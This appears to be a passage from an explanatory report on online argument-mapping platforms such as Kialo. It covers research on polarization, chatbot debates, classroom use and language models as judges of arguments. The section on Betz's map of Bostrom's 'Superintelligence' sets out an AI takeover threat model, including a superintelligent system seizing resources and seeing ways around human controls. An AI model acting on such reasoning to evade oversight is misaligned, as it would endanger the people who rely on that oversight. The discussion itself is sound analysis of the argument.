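A layout closer to a Kialo page had no such effect. For the Engaging News Project, Stroud and Scacco (2015), in *Restructuring Comment Sections*, showed 727 Americans an article about marijuana laws. One group then saw eleven comments in a single column. A second saw the same comments in three columns, for supporters, opponents and people with questions or other remarks. A third saw no comments. (The column for questions would have suited the resident who wanted to know what the council meant by the centre.)

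The three-column layout encouraged participation, with 26% of people leaving a comment, compared with 17% in the single-column version. But the three groups did not differ in their opinions on legalization, how extreme those opinions were, or how open they were to people who disagreed. The typical participant spent less than two minutes with the comments, which is very little time to become more tolerant.

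Position on the page also mattered. Participants clicked "Like" on comments against legalization an average of 0.45 times when these were in the right-hand column and 0.68 times when all the comments were in one column. Stroud and Scacco suspect that people paid less attention to the column farthest to the right. Kialo also puts its cons on the right, and although nobody has shown that its readers neglect them for that reason, the company could easily test this by swapping the columns for half of its visitors.

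### Do counterarguments harden opinions?

An argument map could instead make polarization worse. A shopkeeper who adds "Shops would lose customers" may find twelve cons beneath it by the evening. If people respond to counterarguments by holding their views more strongly, a site that collects counterarguments would make those views more extreme. Researchers call this reaction a backfire effect, and some early work on correcting false beliefs seemed to find it.

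Later studies mostly did not find that opposing arguments harden people's opinions, but they may have used issues that participants hardly cared about. To address this, Velez and Liu (2024) asked people which political issues mattered most to them and had GPT-3, an early large language model, write counterarguments to each person's position. According to Wippell's summary for the American Political Science Association, people in the first two experiments either moderated their views or did not change significantly. In the third, the counterarguments were longer and more intense, but opinions still did not harden. People became more extreme only in the last two experiments, where the arguments were vitriolic and insulting.

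This should reassure anyone who runs a well-kept map. Objections such as "Those cities had better public transport" are not insulting, and a moderator can remove insults. The lower toxicity on the Deliberatorium also matters more than it first seemed, because hostile wording appears to do the damage. But participants in these experiments read machine-written arguments. The shopkeeper would be reading her neighbours' arguments, in public, and twelve polite objections from people she knows may feel like an attack.

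### Arguing with someone

Experiments on live argument without maps help to show which parts of arguing affect polarization. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked 203 people to defend either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing, while peers judged how well they did. Defending the opposite side reduced both hostility towards opponents and polarization of opinions. Kialo lets users write arguments for the side they oppose but does not require them to.

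*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when people argued with a chatbot. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers told some people to argue for their own view and others to argue against it. The chatbot took the opposing side and was either combative or cooperative.

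People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against it. The gap between their ratings of people who agreed and disagreed with them also shrank by 0.21 more. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot took the opposite side, so people who argued against their own view heard the best reasons to keep it. A driver defending the ban, for example, would hear the case for keeping her car, while a driver opposing it would hear the cyclists' case. A cooperative chatbot partly offset this, since people who argued against their own view warmed more to the other side in a discussion than in a debate.

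The benefits were modest and may not have lasted. When participants returned two weeks later, the warmer feelings had gone, although the second session was about a different issue, which could explain some of the change. A third of the participants did not return. With only 58 essay writers for comparison, the experiment provided little evidence on whether an AI partner is better than none.

A typical Kialo user argues for their own side and finds the other side's replies underneath, which resembles the arrangement that worked best with the chatbot. But the chatbot replied immediately and asked participants to elaborate when they were vague, in conversations that lasted about sixteen minutes. On a map, a reply may take days to arrive, and the user may never see it.

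### Classrooms

Students have time to learn a difficult format and a teacher who can make them read the replies, while visitors to a public debate get no course or teacher. Klein, Spada and Paulson cite Twardy's 2004 work as evidence that mapping tools support critical thinking and that users need intensive training to become proficient. The students may therefore owe their progress as much to the training as to the diagrams.

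A useful test of whether Kialo Edu improves reasoning would have some classes map a debate while others discussed it in the ordinary way, then ask all the students to assess an argument on a new topic without the software. The doctoral seminar on development aid produced only students' impressions. Kialo Edu's count of classroom discussions shows that teachers use the site, perhaps for good reasons such as getting quiet students to contribute, but it doesn't measure whether anyone learned to reason better.

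## What do the debates about AI contain, and how has AI research used these platforms?

Kialo Edu publishes a list of more than a hundred questions about AI for teachers to use in class debates. The questions about jobs include whether AI will create more work than it destroys and whether companies that replace employees with AI should pay a tax. Those about consciousness and rights include "Will AI become self-aware?" and "Should AI be given legal personhood or rights?" Those about regulation cover global rules, ethical audits and facial recognition. None of the questions mentions human extinction, and the closest is whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

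The list shows what Kialo's staff think suits students, but not what people on the public site have argued about AI, how large those debates are or when anyone last added to them. Some of the AI questions on it fit the format badly. "Who is liable if AI makes a mistake?" has no pros or cons until somebody proposes an answer. "Will AI lead to mass unemployment?" fits a pro/con tree, but answering it requires a forecast, which listing reasons on each side doesn't produce.

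Search engines show part of one student discussion on Kialo Edu, with the thesis that AI does society more harm than good. The first three pros are that AI frees people from routine tasks, speeds up discovery and personalises services. All three count against the thesis, so they belong among the cons, where a teacher could quickly move them. The student seems to have read "pro" as "in favour of AI" instead of "in favour of the thesis".

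### Can computers think?

Debategraph's founders had a map about AI online before the site's official launch. Open to Persuasion's *Can computers think?* (2007) announced an editable version of seven posters that Robert Horn and a team at Stanford had published in 1999. The posters covered more than 800 arguments by over 300 thinkers. The forum post *Visual maps of the historical arguments in the topic, "Can computers think?"* lists the posters' questions, which include whether a computer has to be conscious to think and whether connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's language models, can think.

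Horn's team took years to make the posters, and the debate continued after they were printed. The online version was meant to solve both problems by letting anyone add to it. Unless users have done so, the map stops in the 1990s, long before computers could hold a convincing conversation.

A self-described hardline Wittgensteinian commented under DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*, a copy of the announcement, that virtually all the boxes seemed confused. (Wittgenstein thought that many philosophical problems come from misunderstandings of language.) The reply was that users could correct a confused map over time and add arguments about how the debate was framed, though a Wittgensteinian might prefer to delete some of the maps altogether. Someone who thinks the question makes no sense has no pro or con to offer, like the resident who asked what the council meant by the centre.

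### A branch of the argument for AI risk

A detailed map on AI risk exists in Argdown, the notation that succeeded Argunet. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the central argument of Bostrom's 2014 book. It is one philosopher's reconstruction of another's case, so nobody is debating in it. One branch runs as follows, in simplified wording:

- Thesis: If machines become superintelligent, the extinction of human civilization is a plausible default outcome.
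  - Support: A superintelligent system would probably take control of all the resources on Earth.
    - Support: Somebody may well create such a system this century.
      - Support: Intelligent systems can help to improve themselves, which speeds up their development.

The take-over claim has three other supports. The system would have the means to take control. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. And whatever its goals were, it would probably seek more resources to pursue them, which he calls instrumental convergence. Betz draws a separate arrow from each, but the argument seems to need all three, since a system that could take control but had no reason to would pose little threat. The map doesn't show this dependence, and neither would Kialo, where three pros look like three independent reasons.

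The map is more revealing about policy. Betz uses the same thesis to support slowing the development of superintelligence and to support starting research early. He writes out the case for an early start in full, roughly like this:

1. The risks of superintelligence are great.
2. Reducing them will take a period of serious preparation.
3. Society will prepare only once much of it takes the prospect seriously.
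4. That will happen only once a large research effort is under way.
5. The earlier the effort begins, the longer it will take to succeed.
6. So an earlier start gives society longer to prepare.
7. More time to prepare is better.
8. So a serious research effort should begin.

Laying out the steps reveals a gap before the sixth. The third and fourth premises cover what must happen before society prepares, but don't establish that society will prepare once it has happened. If the public ignored the research for twenty years, starting early would have gained nothing.

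The argument's premise about the best time to begin research is also of little use now. Betz dated the file April 2017, and companies have since begun a very large research effort, so the current question is whether to slow it down.

Nothing in the map opposes the thesis. Its two objections are to policies, and both assume the danger is real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses what sceptics say in the media. It mentions Nick Clegg, then at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Two of the three arguments that the paper reconstructs would make good additions to the map, though in different places.

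The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It doesn't contradict Betz's thesis, because a danger can be real and still distract people from other problems, so adding it to his map would require a new claim about priorities. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have chances to step in before disaster, attacks the take-over claim directly. Betz's map doesn't include this objection, but it already contains a possible answer, that a superintelligent system would see ways around human controls that people had missed.

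### Arguments about dates and probabilities

Some disagreements about AI are about how much or how soon, and a pro/con tree has no place for the amount. In *Epistemic maps for AI debates or for other issues*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of a project on modelling AI risk gave an example. Arranged as on Kialo, it looks like this:

- Comparison with the brain suggests that computers are already powerful enough to run an AI.
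  - Con: Training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one.
    - Pro: The computing power for that is 30 years away.
      - Con: Aiming directly at a goal is more efficient than evolution.
        - Con: Nobody knows exactly what the goal is.
        - Pro: Engineers managed anyway with computer vision.

The project member argued that each claim changes the expected date of powerful AI, and that judging a claim's strength doesn't show by how much. The 30 years hardly change if aiming directly at a goal is twice as efficient as evolution, but most of the wait may disappear if it is a million times as efficient. Kialo's voters could give the claim an average impact of 3 in either case. The last pro is also dated, since language models would now be the obvious example.

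*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a tree in which users enter their own probabilities for different routes to catastrophe and see how much the total probability depends on each assumption. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built it outside the four platforms. If a catastrophe requires three steps and a user gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is 12.5%. Raising one step to 80% brings it to 20%. Two people with very different totals can find the step they disagree about, which is useful even if both are guessing. But the total leaves out any route that nobody thought to include.

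### Kialo as research data

AI researchers have mostly used Kialo as a source of data, whatever the topic of the debate. Its claims are short, users have edited many of them, and each is labelled as for or against its parent claim. Researchers would have to pay people to label the replies in an ordinary comment thread this way.

In 2019, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie collected more than 47,000 claims on 741 topics and trained programs to predict their impact votes. Programs given a claim along with the claims above it predicted the votes better than programs given the claim alone. This is unsurprising, since many claims make little sense out of context.

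In 2021, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth assembled more than 377,000 pairs of earlier and later versions of claims and trained programs to pick the better version, assuming that editing improves a claim. Both versions usually make the same point, so a judge's opinion on the issue matters less. The programs also worked on topics they had not been trained on. But an edit may only correct a spelling mistake or repair a link, so the method probably measures how well a claim is written more than how good the argument is.

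*GraphNLI*, by Agarwal, Young and colleagues, predicts whether a reply supports or attacks its parent. The program starts from the reply, moves up the tree towards the thesis and combines the text along the way. It was right 83% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. At that rate it would mislabel about 11 replies in a debate of median size. A mistake near the top does the most damage because it reverses the apparent side of every reply beneath it.

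All of these programs needed thousands of examples of one task. Researchers now often describe the task to a general language model in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, and use its answer.

### Language models as judges of arguments

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models that anyone can download. The models compared pairs of arguments on 20 topics and decided which was more logical, which was more persuasive and which did more to help resolve the disagreement. People had already made the same 13,952 comparisons.

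The researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ. The probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* is

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ),

so an argument of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The best model, a version of Llama, reached an agreement with people of 0.493, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its rankings correlated with the human ones at between 0.33 and 0.48. That sounds mediocre, but only one person had judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second person would have agreed with the first. The models also came from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

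*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, with AI safety among its topics. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on questions that no experiment can settle. Raters scored each critique on several scales, including how central its target is to the text and how strongly it refutes that target. Cooper and colleagues use the product of these two scores. In one of their examples, a text states that perfect memory makes AI potentially dangerous, and a critic replies that it doesn't *necessarily* make AI dangerous. The reply may be right, but it disputes a claim the text doesn't make, so the product is close to zero. Kialo's additive formula would score it higher.

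GPT-5 was the best of the models tested. Its scores differed from the main rater's first scores by an average of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three other human raters differed from her by 0.14 to 0.16. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models are getting close to experts. The human raters were colleagues on the same project, which may have helped them agree. The critiques written by models were mostly weak and often easy to recognise, which may have helped the models too. The test is from September 2025, and newer models may now match the human raters.

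Claude Opus 4 gave one bad objection a score of 0.9, while human raters gave it 0 or close to it. The objection was to a text that claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral content comes in with the second premise, which makes that belief true. If the model's scores had set the display order in a debate, the objection would have appeared near the top.

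### Language models as map builders and moderators

Building a map requires deciding where each claim belongs, as well as judging single arguments. Betz is also working on this. His Argunauts project, listed by the research group CompPhil²MMAE, aims to teach open language models to analyse arguments and map them in Argdown.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has AI agents debate each other while the system records which claims depend on which. In a debate on whether AI should have rights, one agent argued as a panpsychist, someone who thinks that consciousness is a basic feature of the world. It assumed that AI has a high φ, a measure of how much a system integrates information, and that φ corresponds to consciousness. It concluded that AI is probably conscious and argued that it should therefore have rights.

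The other agent, a sceptic, replied that nobody can currently tell whether AI is conscious, but it could not explain why this uncertainty should count against rights rather than in favour of protecting AI as a precaution. The system's confidence in two of the sceptic's main claims fell to 0.50. The system produced this score itself, so it is weak evidence about AI rights. The record of dependencies is more useful because, if somebody showed that φ has nothing to do with consciousness, a reader could use the record to find every conclusion that needs rechecking. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread had asked for this feature, which Kialo's impact votes don't provide.

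A language model could draft in minutes the kind of map that took people 160 hours in the Italian trial. It could also recognise when two claims make the same point in different words, or split a claim that makes two points. People would still have to check the draft, which would be slow if errors were frequent and as hard to spot as the mistake about Aunt Dahlia.

Using a model to decide what gets published is riskier. A single model that approved claims across the whole site would apply the same leanings everywhere, including in debates about AI, while human moderators' leanings at least vary from one debate to the next. It would be safer to use a model to generate questions for contributors before a claim is published. A question about whether the benefits of AI supported the thesis that AI does more harm than good could have led the student to move those claims.
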